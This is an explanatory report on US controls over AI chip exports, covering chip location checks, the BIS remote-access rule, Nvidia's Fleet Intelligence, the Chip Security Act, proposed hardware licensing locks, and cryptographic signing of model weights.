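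Resales would be the hardest to record. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia's chips reach many buyers through a few large distributors and then numerous small resellers around the world. To cover those later sales, a registry would need cooperation from resellers and foreign governments, which BIS may not get everywhere. An entry is also only the filer's claim. A shell company can truthfully register a chip in Malaysia and ship it to China the next day, and the entry will look correct until the chip misses a check.

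### What location leaves unanswered

Finding a diverted chip doesn't stop anyone from using it. As Infobae points out, the Chip Security Act would let officials locate chips but not disable them.

A more common problem may be remote use of a chip that never moves. Some Chinese companies rent computing power from foreign data centres equipped with Nvidia chips instead of buying the chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A chip in Kuala Lumpur that responds to its landmark in under a millisecond would correctly pass every location check, even if a barred company in Beijing were training a model on it. The unsigned outline puts this case outside the scope of location verification.

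To catch remote use, an authority would need to know who rents the chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing power cloud providers supply to each customer, and rate the effectiveness of these audits as medium. A barred company could still rent through an intermediary, much as smugglers buy chips through one.

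## What do US law and Nvidia require today?

Since 19 November 2026, a data centre abroad has needed a US licence to rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company, even through an intermediary. As of early December 2026, no US law yet requires proof of an AI chip's location. Nvidia has announced such a requirement for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, and Congress is close to passing one for exporters.

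| Measure | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences for advanced chips | Binding | Permission to send chips to China, or to Chinese companies anywhere |
| Remote-access rule | Binding | Permission to rent such companies a large amount of computing power |
| Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia's policy | Non-US neoclouds must run Nvidia's monitoring software |
| Chip Security Act | Proposed, as part of the annual defence bill | Exporters must have some way to show that nobody has diverted their chips |

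### Export licences

US licence requirements depend on where a buyer is headquartered as well as where it is located. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that the requirement still covers those companies' subsidiaries in other countries, so an exporter needs a licence to supply a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia.

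In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. The recipient must also screen its own customers, so that barred parties can't use the chips remotely. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip it could ship to China under licence, according to Eastland's Bloomberg article *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

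These licences exist only on paper. An H200 that a smuggler takes to Shenzhen without one works as well as any other.

### The remote-access rule

BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user, so a company that couldn't legally buy chips could often rent them. A new rule, which BIS released in mid-November, restricts this. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that covered chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a restricted company access to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in US export rules, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A restricted company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. The limit equals about 750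 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

BIS counts linked data centres together if they share resources or workloads, so two linked sites that each rent 400 H100s to the same Chinese company are over the limit. If the company rented 400 from each of two unconnected providers, it would apparently stay under the limit, but it would struggle to use all 800 chips as one machine. The rule should therefore hinder smaller jobs less than the training of large models, which takes many chips working together. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

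The requirement still applies when a company rents through an intermediary. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers that train or supply models for restricted companies. If a data centre in Kuala Lumpur takes on a large Chinese tenant in 2027, the operator will need a BIS licence for chips it already owns, even if they arrived years earlier. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), operators that already serve such tenants have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence, which gives them until 17 February 2027.

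Suppliers do most of the checking. They must keep records of how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including who owns those customers. The rule's definition of "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and if a data centre refuses to answer, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before shipping. Attestation helps little because a chip's signed result does not identify the chip's user. Suppliers therefore rely on ownership paperwork, which a shell company can falsify as easily when it is a data centre's customer as when it buys chips.

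The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients with US headquarters are exempt but must report monthly. The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced. Katten says the rescission includes the Data Center Validated End-User programme, so approved foreign data centres would no longer have to keep inventory logs or report twice a year.

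BIS's legal authority for this rule is uncertain. BIS bases the rule on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS appears to be expanding its authority from the export of chips to a service that non-US companies provide with them. BIS itself had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate such services. The House has passed that bill, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026).

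The doubt is probably greatest for chips that are already abroad. BIS can attach conditions to the export of a server, but a Malaysian company can change tenants without any hardware moving. Nvidia has asked Congress to write the rule into law, and Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act, another bill on its way into the defence package, has provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies.

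### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's own requirement began as a maintenance tool. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software to monitor the power use, temperature and faults of a data centre's GPUs. The software could read data from the GPUs but not change their settings. Nvidia also said that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors.

By May 2026, when Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available for free, the software could also attest GPUs. An agent, a small program on each server, collects signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with Nvidia's reference values and returns a pass or a fail. These checks run daily or on demand. A pass shows that the GPU is genuine and that its firmware and configuration match the reference values. Customers can read the agent's code, but Nvidia still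 does the verification.

Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It monitors Hopper GPUs, such as the H100 and H200, without attestation. This limit comes from Fleet Intelligence, since an H100 can attest in confidential mode. The tool's information about a Hopper GPU therefore comes from software on the server, which whoever controls the server could alter.

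On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require non-US neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia described it as a secure tool for verifying the location and identity of customers' products. BIS audits use the records, according to *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026).

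"Verifying" seems too strong a word for location. In Nvidia's May description, a dashboard shows GPUs by "compute zone", a group of servers enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. The description doesn't mention landmark servers or timing of replies, so the location appears to be whatever the customer declared at enrolment. Unless Nvidia has added a location measurement since May, a dishonest neocloud could enrol a Shenzhen server as being in Kuala Lumpur, and its GPUs would still pass their daily check.

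Declared locations still give BIS a list to compare with sales records, and give an inspector a reason to visit a particular building. Nvidia says it will continue its own checks at customer sites after shipment. A neocloud that lies to Nvidia also risks losing its chip supply, which may worry it more than a fine. One US reseller with a hub in Malaysia told Martin it would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

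Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but it gives no total for comparison. Nvidia's own cloud service runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs, so 100,000 is unlikely to be a large share of those in use worldwide. The figure also doesn't separate GPUs that can attest from Hoppers that the tool can only monitor, or foreign neoclouds from American customers, so it doesn't show how many of the GPUs most at risk of diversion the tool covers.

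### The Megaspeed case

Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, show how software checks and site visits can both fail. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia tried to inspect the chips Megaspeed had received and that Megaspeed blocked some of the inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. Huang said that data centres often keep new computers in their boxes for weeks or months, and that Nvidia got the impression Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes".

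A boxed GPU can't respond to Fleet Intelligence or a landmark server, so somebody has to open the box to check it, and the owner can refuse. As a remedy, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sale list, which stops later sales but doesn't affect chips already delivered. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. The Justice Department is still investigating.

Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the diversion happened far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer". If he is right, many of the companies involved have no contract with Nvidia, so any conditions it imposes on neoclouds may not apply to them. The Chip Security Act would cover more of the chain by placing a legal duty on every exporter and reseller.

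### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Its supporters then sought to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. By mid-July it was in a package of amendments to the Senate's version, according to a news report reproduced in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's bill stalled.

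According to Eastland's unnamed sources, negotiators made minimal changes to the Act, and on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve putting it into the final defence bill. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it. A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which passed the Senate in May 2026, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office.

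Until the final package appears, the best guide to the Act is the version in Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House's defence bill in June. It covers chips and computers in export classifications 3A090, 4A090 and 5A002.z, and similar products, if their makers design or market them for data centres. It leaves out central processors and most network switch chips, and sets no requirements for chips inside the United States. A company that only manufactures chips to another company's design is exempt from the security mechanisms, but the Commerce Department could still demand information from it.

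Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to an arms-embargoed country or another that the department names. Huizenga's text accepts:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site;
- regular statements that every chip is accounted for, from a US company, its subsidiary or another body that the department considers reliable;
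- the delay method, with a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware;
- other mechanisms that the department decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

The "attestations" in the text are statements made by a company, not data signed by a chip. They come with a demanding condition that the US company keep continuous control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. An American cloud company with its own data centre in Malaysia could meet this condition more easily than a Malaysian neocloud. Fleet Intelligence, as Nvidia described it in May, wouldn't qualify as the delay method, but it might be accepted under the last item if officials had enough confidence in the locations customers declare.

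An exporter could therefore comply through audits alone if the department allowed it, without any technical check of where the chips are. The Megaspeed case suggests that the quality of an audit depends on the auditors' access, and alleged smugglers have prepared for visits. In one case, defendants allegedly used hair dryers to move labels between machines, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting the bill. The bill would let the department respond by setting stricter methods for some regions or companies.

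Reporting duties have become weaker since 2025. The House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a July 2025 draft, would have required licence holders to promptly report any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering. The June 2026 text only says that the final rule "may" require a report if a mechanism still can't confirm that a chip is where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs. However, the department could keep a record of each chip's location and user, in effect a chip registry, and could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, manufacturing, selling, exporting or guarding the chips.

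The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would require ten more staff at BIS and cost the government $12 million through 2031. The money would pay for writing regulations, handling licences, finding unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress. Chipmakers or exporters would presumably have to pay for a network of landmark servers, which the estimate doesn't cover. The department could waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on US competitiveness, conflicted with national security and left a problem with foreign chips that other export powers hadn't solved. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

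The department would study stronger mechanisms within two years of enactment, and then annually for three years. The study would have to cover ways to prevent tampering and any other method the department considers suitable for preventing unauthorised use. The marked-up July 2025 draft also lists methods for checking a chip's workload and for changing how illicitly acquired chips function, but the June 2026 text includes neither. If the department considers a stronger mechanism appropriate, it could require it within two years of finishing the study. If enactment came in December 2026, the first such requirement could come as late as the end of 2030.

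Chipmakers' main protection is a clause under which the Act does not direct the department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch lets somebody disable a chip remotely, and geofencing makes a chip work only in permitted places. The Act also does not direct it to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

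The clause removes a duty to require these things but does not ban any of them, and a neighbouring clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers under export law. A future department that wanted kill switches could argue that the power to require stronger mechanisms covers them. Chipmakers could reply that Congress singled out kill switches and geofencing because it didn't want the Act to lead to either.

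## Could chips refuse to work without an authority's permission?

Under chip licensing, a chip works fully only while it holds a valid operating licence. Unlike an export licence, this is a small, signed digital file that the chip itself reads. The authority disables the chip by not issuing the next licence. This works even if the chip has been smuggled into a shielded building with no internet connection, where a kill switch's signal would never arrive.

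Intel already sells a similar system, On Demand, in which customers buy licences that unlock certain functions of a chip, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). For AI chips, such licensing exists only in designs and proposals. The Chip Security Act does not direct officials to require a kill switch.

### How a chip would check its licence

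Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out a simple version. If chip 4471 used it in a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, the steps would be:

1. The owner sends the authority the chip's number, perhaps with details of where the chip is and what it is for.
2. If the authority approves, it signs a file that contains the chip's number, a licence number and a limit on use, such as 10^15 clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor's work).
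3. The owner loads the file onto the chip. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the file names chip 4471, and confirms that the licence number is higher than any it has already used.
4. The chip permanently records the licence number, so that nobody can use the file twice, and adds 10^15 cycles to its allowance.
5. The chip subtracts cycles as it runs. When the allowance reaches zero, it looks for another licence and halts if there isn't one.

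At 1.5 billion cycles a second, this licence would last 10^15 / (1.5 × 10^9) ≈ 667,000 seconds, or about 7.7 days.

Petrie's licence has no expiry date. An authority could add one, but the chip would then need an internal clock that its owner couldn't turn back. Without expiry dates, owners can save up licences and keep using their chips after the authority stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that the authority ask for signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. Alternatively, the chip could generate a nonce and accept only a licence made for that nonce.

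Licensing gives the authority no more information about a chip's location than attestation does. If a shell company in Malaysia ships chip 4471 to Shenzhen, the company can keep applying for licences and emailing them to China. The authority has to discover the diversion some other way, such as through an inspection or a delay check. It can then stop the chip from working by refusing further licences, which it couldn't do with attestation alone.

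### What the chip needs

| Part | Why the chip needs it | Does Nvidia's H100 have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot, with protection against old firmware | Otherwise the owner could install firmware without the licence check | Yes |
| The authority's public key | To recognise genuine licences | No, but signed firmware could contain it |
| A fixed chip number | To stop one licence from unlocking thousands of chips | Yes |
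| A counter that nobody can reset | To stop the owner from reusing a licence | Yes for firmware versions; possibly too small for licences |
| A meter of use | To know when the allowance has run out | Only counters that were not built to resist tampering |
| Tamper protection | To stop the owner from bypassing the other parts | Not against serious physical attack |

The chip has to stop the owner from replacing the authority's public key with another, because the owner could then sign licences at home.

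Petrie infers from Nvidia's public documents that the H100 has the most important features for this, but can't tell how much secure memory is free. A chip can record each licence by permanently changing one bit, and there may be only tens or hundreds of spare bits. Five years of quarterly licences would need 20 bits, while weekly licences would need 260, which might not fit.

Tamper protection is the largest gap, because chipmakers have mostly designed security features to protect the chip's user from other people. Under licensing, the user is the likely attacker and has physical access to the chip.

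### Where the proposals put the lock

Firmware is the quickest way to add a licensing requirement to chips. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a chipmaker could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and could send it to chips it had already sold. But the owner would have to install the update, and nobody holding a smuggled H100 has a reason to. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of future purchases or of the warranty, but a smuggler may not care about either. Firmware licensing would therefore do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that Epoch AI estimates are already in China illegally.

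RAND, a US think tank, proposed two mechanisms in 2024, called Offline Licensing and Fixed Set. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes Offline Licensing as a system in which a chip whose licence runs out keeps running at 1 per cent of its normal performance. Under Fixed Set, chips in an approved group could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. A smuggler could still use the chips, but would struggle to combine them into a cluster large enough to train a leading model.

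The Fixed Set depends on large training runs needing fast connections, but that need is decreasing. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest models.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working if its firmware was out of date or if it lacked a current licence where the rules required one. The chipmaker or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. Compulsory firmware updates would let the chipmaker close security holes even if owners preferred to leave them open, but they would also force owners to accept whatever else the chipmaker put in the updates.

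CNAS proposed starting with firmware on chips exported to places with a high risk of diversion. Later chips would show evidence of tampering, and eventually chips would resist it. CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. It suggested that the Commerce Department encourage them by promising easier access to export markets for chips with the right features.

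*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks throughout a chip, each controlling a simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. Each block would generate its own nonce, check its own licence and track its own allowance. If enough blocks stopped their operations, the chip would give wrong answers. A block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion.

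Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would enforce rules more detailed than whether a chip may run, such as a limit on the size of a computation. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), from the website of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, requires that nobody be able to bypass the check, even by skilled physical tampering, without permanently ruining the chip. It also requires that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

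Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a design in which an auditable "guarantee processor" would monitor the AI chip and a secure enclosure would protect both. The processor would accept new rules only from parties named in advance. An enclosure that shows evidence of tampering is enough if a developer only wants to prove what it did in the past, but a promise about future conduct requires one that permanently disables the chip before an intruder can bypass the rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect the design to be most useful for agreements between countries.

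Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, but their own estimates suggest that hardware built into the chip is unlikely to be ready by then. They allow one to four years to add it to all leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop mattering at the frontier. If chipmakers started in December 2026, the whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years and finish between 2030 and 2034. Retrofitting existing chips would be faster, but the added parts might be easier for an attacker to separate from the chip.

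Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, wants to make licensing a legal requirement. In 2025 he planned a bill that would stop chips from booting without the proper export licence, Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The publication considered this much harder than finding a chip's location. Foster co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, but in November 2026 he said he would propose something stricter next year. Advanced processors would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting, Infobae reports. He hasn't published the text, so it isn't clear who would sign the licences, how often chips would need new ones, or what would happen to a chip that never connects.

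### How ready is the technology?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* grades 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist, and "near-term" means that engineers could build the mechanism without new research. "Requires R&D" means that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. "Speculative" means that there is no clear way to build it. These are its grades for the mechanisms closest to licensing:

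| Mechanism | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a chip's operations securely | Requires R&D | Existing counters are for debugging, not for use against a hostile owner |
| Licences that a co-processor on the chip checks | Near-term on existing security features; requires R&D against states | Commercial attestation works, but not against a state that holds the chip |
| FlexHEGs | Requires R&D | Strong physical security could take several years |
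| Off-switches inside the chip | Requires R&D | New hardware takes years to design and to displace older chips |
| Slowing or disabling chips remotely | Requires R&D; politically speculative | Many states will refuse to give others this power |
| Limiting connections between chips | Speculative on the chip; near-term for limits on cluster size | No such chips exist, and training needs fast links less than before |
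| Joint approval of training runs | Speculative | No prototype, and no plan for a party that doesn't answer |
| Licences for large training runs | Deployable as a reporting duty; requires R&D in hardware | Laws already set thresholds, but chips don't enforce them |

Most of the mechanisms it rates as fully deployable don't involve new chips. They include physical inspections, export controls and cloud companies' power to close accounts. Its grades are based on a review of published proposals, and it uses the more cautious assessment where sources disagreed. The grades are a reasonable guide to what people have built, but they can't show whether a lock would survive an attack nobody has tried.

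### What if the authority makes a mistake?

Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 chips, and each needs a new licence four times a year. If the authority wrongly refuses one in 1,000 of those 40,000 renewals, the company has 40 wrongful stoppages a year.

The error rate is invented, since nobody has run such a scheme. Petrie and Aarne say that false alarms should be rare but don't give a number. If the company replaced faulty GPUs at the rate found in the 1,056-GPU fleet, 0.45 per cent a year, it would replace 45 of its 10,000 annually. The 40 stoppages could still be more disruptive, because the company can replace a broken chip from its own stock, whereas only the authority can correct a wrongful refusal.

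At the same error rate, weekly licences would cause 520 mistaken stoppages a year and daily licences 3,650. An authority needs short licences to cut off smugglers quickly, but shorter licences also mean that honest owners' chips are stopped by mistake more often. O'Gara and colleagues list the right size of a licence as an open question.

Large training jobs are especially vulnerable to mistaken refusals because they need many chips at once. If the authority wrongly refuses one renewal in 1,000, and 1,000 chips in one job renew on the same day, the chance that it refuses none of them is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. This assumes that errors are independent, but a clerk who marks the wrong company as barred could stop all of that company's chips at once.

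The authority could also go offline. If the 10,000 renewals are spread evenly over each quarter, about 110 chips will run out of permission each day of the outage. After a week, about 770 will have stopped. Letting owners renew two weeks early would prevent this but would also give smugglers two more weeks.

Petrie's 2025 paper recommends licences that last for days, to leave time to restore a broken connection. In an emergency, people could send licences by satellite or carry them on storage devices. These remedies work if the network is down, but not if the authority can't sign licences. In the 2025 design, every block's allowance also resets to zero when the chip is switched off, so a data centre that lost power while the authority was down couldn't restart any of its chips until the authority was working again. The 2024 design handles power cuts better, because a chip could store several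 unused licences and would lose only what was left of the current one.

### Can the lock withstand its owner?

Nobody has shown that chips can refuse to work without an authority's permission. In one known attack, someone loads altered firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment when secure boot checks the firmware's signature. Petrie and Aarne explain that the check can wrongly succeed if the chip has no protection against this.

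Petrie replied in 2024 that physical attacks may need expensive equipment and may be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This is a fair point if a smuggler has to attack every chip in a laboratory, but it would no longer hold if somebody worked out the attack once and sold a cheap device that performed it.

The embedded blocks offer stronger protection than ordinary security, which an attacker can break through a single weak point. To get past the blocks, an attacker would have to defeat most of several thousand of them without damaging the circuits beside them. Identical blocks could all share one design flaw, so Petrie recommends putting several independently designed types on each chip.

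*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says 40,000 transistors per block are probably too few once designers add protection against voltage attacks and leaks of secret data. Leaks matter less for Petrie's main design, which stores no secret on the chip. Voltage attacks do matter, but even if each block needed three times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would use only 1.5 per cent of an H100's transistors. The more serious problem is that no one has built the design.

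The taxonomy also argues that tamper resistance doesn't have to be perfect. Against companies and criminals, breaking the lock only has to cost more than obeying the rules. A state with a specialised laboratory could edit a few chips but not thousands, and the aim there is to make tampering leave evidence. That evidence is useful in a country that has agreed to inspections, but not for smuggled chips, which no inspector will see and which are the main reason for wanting licences. A state might also plant a flaw in the chip during design or manufacture that would let it unlock every copy.

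Supporters hope that reliable locks would let governments relax other rules. CNAS argued that licensing could reduce the need for broad export controls, which cost US chipmakers sales, and allow controls on particular users instead. O'Gara and colleagues, however, expect that governments would need extremely high confidence before rolling back controls, and would probably still want several layers of defence. On the present evidence, licensing might justify extra sales to a friendly country with some risk of diversion, but hardly to a country whose government would help to break the lock.

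### Nvidia's limit on mining

The nearest precedent for such a lock on GPUs is one that Nvidia put on its own gaming cards. In early 2021 these cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia began selling cards that detected Ethereum mining and ran it at about half speed, so that more cards would go to gamers. It sold separate products to miners.

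The first version failed within weeks, when Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit on one card. The limit on later cards held up better, but mining software recovered much of the lost speed within months. By the spring of 2022, a little over a year after the first version came out, developers claimed to have recovered all of it.

Games ran as fast as before, but gamers didn't gain much, because cards remained scarce and expensive throughout 2021. Prices fell in 2022 as mining became less profitable, and Ethereum ended mining that September.

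A chip licence would be easier to build in one respect, because, as Petrie notes, it wouldn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another, so owners couldn't evade it by disguising their work, as miners could try to do. The test driver is the more worrying part of the precedent, because secure boot accepts any firmware with the chipmaker's signature and a high enough version number. If Nvidia signed a version with a faulty licence check, owners who hadn't yet installed a later one could use the faulty version indefinitely.

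### Who would hold the key?

The private key that signs licences would be an attractive target, because a thief could use it to write unlimited licences for every chip that accepts it. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the key could permanently disable all of those chips. Petrie's proposed defences against theft include secure hardware, separate keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several parties must cooperate to sign. To protect against destruction, he proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each backup is another copy that a thief could try to steal.

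The two Petrie designs differ in how they could recover from the theft of the authority's private key. In the 2025 version, the manufacturer builds the matching public key into the circuit, which prevents anyone from swapping it but also means it can't be replaced after a theft. The 2024 version stores the public key in the firmware, where it can be replaced by an update that only the chipmaker can sign. A chipmaker could therefore also replace the regulator's key with its own, or remove the licence check altogether. Petrie thinks that chipmakers should probably not decide who gets a licence, because they have a conflict of interest.

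Even perfect protection of the key wouldn't settle who may refuse permission. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the main objection to remote disablement political, because disablement would give a few chip-producing states, chiefly the United States, power over other countries' infrastructure. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which supporters often cite as a model, can inspect a country's nuclear facilities but can't switch them off. Petrie and colleagues have proposed requiring several governments to approve each licence. According to the taxonomy, they also concede that fully automatic checks of the kind first imagined for flexHEGs are unlikely to be feasible, partly because countries would see them as violating their sovereignty.

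## How is the origin of model weights certified?

A chipmaker can lock a private key inside a GPU, but a key stored in a model's weight files would be copied along with them. Because the weights can't sign statements about themselves, someone has to sign a statement about them and publish it with the files, and users have to check it.

### How a developer signs a model

Suppose the hospital from the first example is about to download the model it will run on patient records. The model consists of 30 files of weights and four smaller files, including its configuration and its tokenizer, which turns text into numbers. Signing and checking it takes five steps:

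1. The developer hashes each of the 34 files.
2. It writes a manifest, which is a list of the file names and their digests.
3. It signs the manifest and publishes the signature next to the model.
4. The hospital downloads everything and checks the signature on the manifest with the developer's public key.
5. The hospital hashes its own copies and compares the digests with the manifest. If a digest differs, or a file is missing or unlisted, it doesn't load the model.

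One signature covers all 34 files, and a mismatch shows which file is wrong.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, released version 1.0 of a tool for certifying the origin of model weights in April 2025. Its signature format, OpenSSF Model Signing, works for any kind of model because it treats the files as plain data. Developers can sign with their own key, with a certificate from their organisation's authority, or through Sigstore, a free public signing service.

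### Signing with an existing login

A developer who signs with its own key has to guard the private half for years and get the public half to every user. Sigstore uses keys that last for minutes instead. As Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, explain, Sigstore ties signatures to people through OpenID Connect, the protocol that lets a website accept a login from Google or GitHub. When a developer signs a model this way:

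1. The signing software creates a new key pair.
2. The developer logs in to an existing account, and the account provider issues a signed token with the developer's email address or account name.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and signs a certificate that binds the new public key to that identity for ten minutes.
4. The software signs the manifest, and Sigstore's transparency log records the signature and the certificate.
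5. The software deletes the private key.

The hospital may check the signature years after the certificate expired, but a signed timestamp from the log or a separate service shows that the developer signed while the certificate was valid. Since the private key no longer exists, nobody can steal it, and Sigstore rarely needs revocation lists. The developer has to protect its login instead, because anyone who takes over the account can get a valid certificate in the developer's name.

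The hospital also has to know which account to expect. A stranger could register an email address that resembles the developer's, alter the model and sign it. The signature would be valid, and the certificate would correctly name the stranger's address. The hospital therefore has to get the right identity from somewhere else, such as the developer's website, and give it to its checking software.

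### How a log proves that an entry is present

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to but can't secretly rewrite. It lets developers discover signatures that somebody else made in their name. For this to work, users should reject any signature that isn't in the log, and they need a way to check whether a signature is there without downloading the whole list.

The log's operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the digests together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one digest is left. This digest, the root, depends on every entry, and the operator signs it.

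Suppose the log has eight entries and the hospital wants proof that the third is one of them. The operator sends three digests: one for entry 4, one for the pair 1–2, and one for the group 5–8. The hospital hashes entry 3 itself and combines the result with the digest for entry 4, then with the digest for 1–2, then with the digest for 5–8. If the result equals the signed root, entry 3 is in the log. To fake this proof, the operator would have to find two inputs with the same digest, which is impractical.

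Each extra digest doubles the number of entries that a proof can cover. Because 2^20 is 1,048,576, a log with about a million entries needs a proof of only 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A log with a billion entries would need 30 digests.

A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one to the hospital and the other to the developer. To catch this, independent monitors have to compare the roots that different people receive.

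The log doesn't prevent wrongful signatures. If a thief signs an altered model through the developer's account, the log will record the signature like any other. The developer will find out only if someone is watching the log for signatures in the developer's name, and by then users may already have loaded the model.

### Who holds the trust anchors, and who uses them?

Software that checks Sigstore signatures has to accept the root certificate of Sigstore's certificate authority and the public key of its log without further proof. Sigstore distributes both in a signed list. When it set up the list in 2021, it gave the signing keys to five people from companies and universities and required at least three of them to approve any change.

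A Sigstore signature also depends on the company that provides the login. If Google issued a token for the developer's account to the wrong person, Sigstore would certify that person as the developer. An organisation that doesn't want to rely on Google or Sigstore can use its own certificate authority, but its users then have to trust that authority.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) names Nvidia's model catalogue, NGC, as one place that already signs models. Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models, so it isn't clear what share of downloaded models have a signature that users could check.

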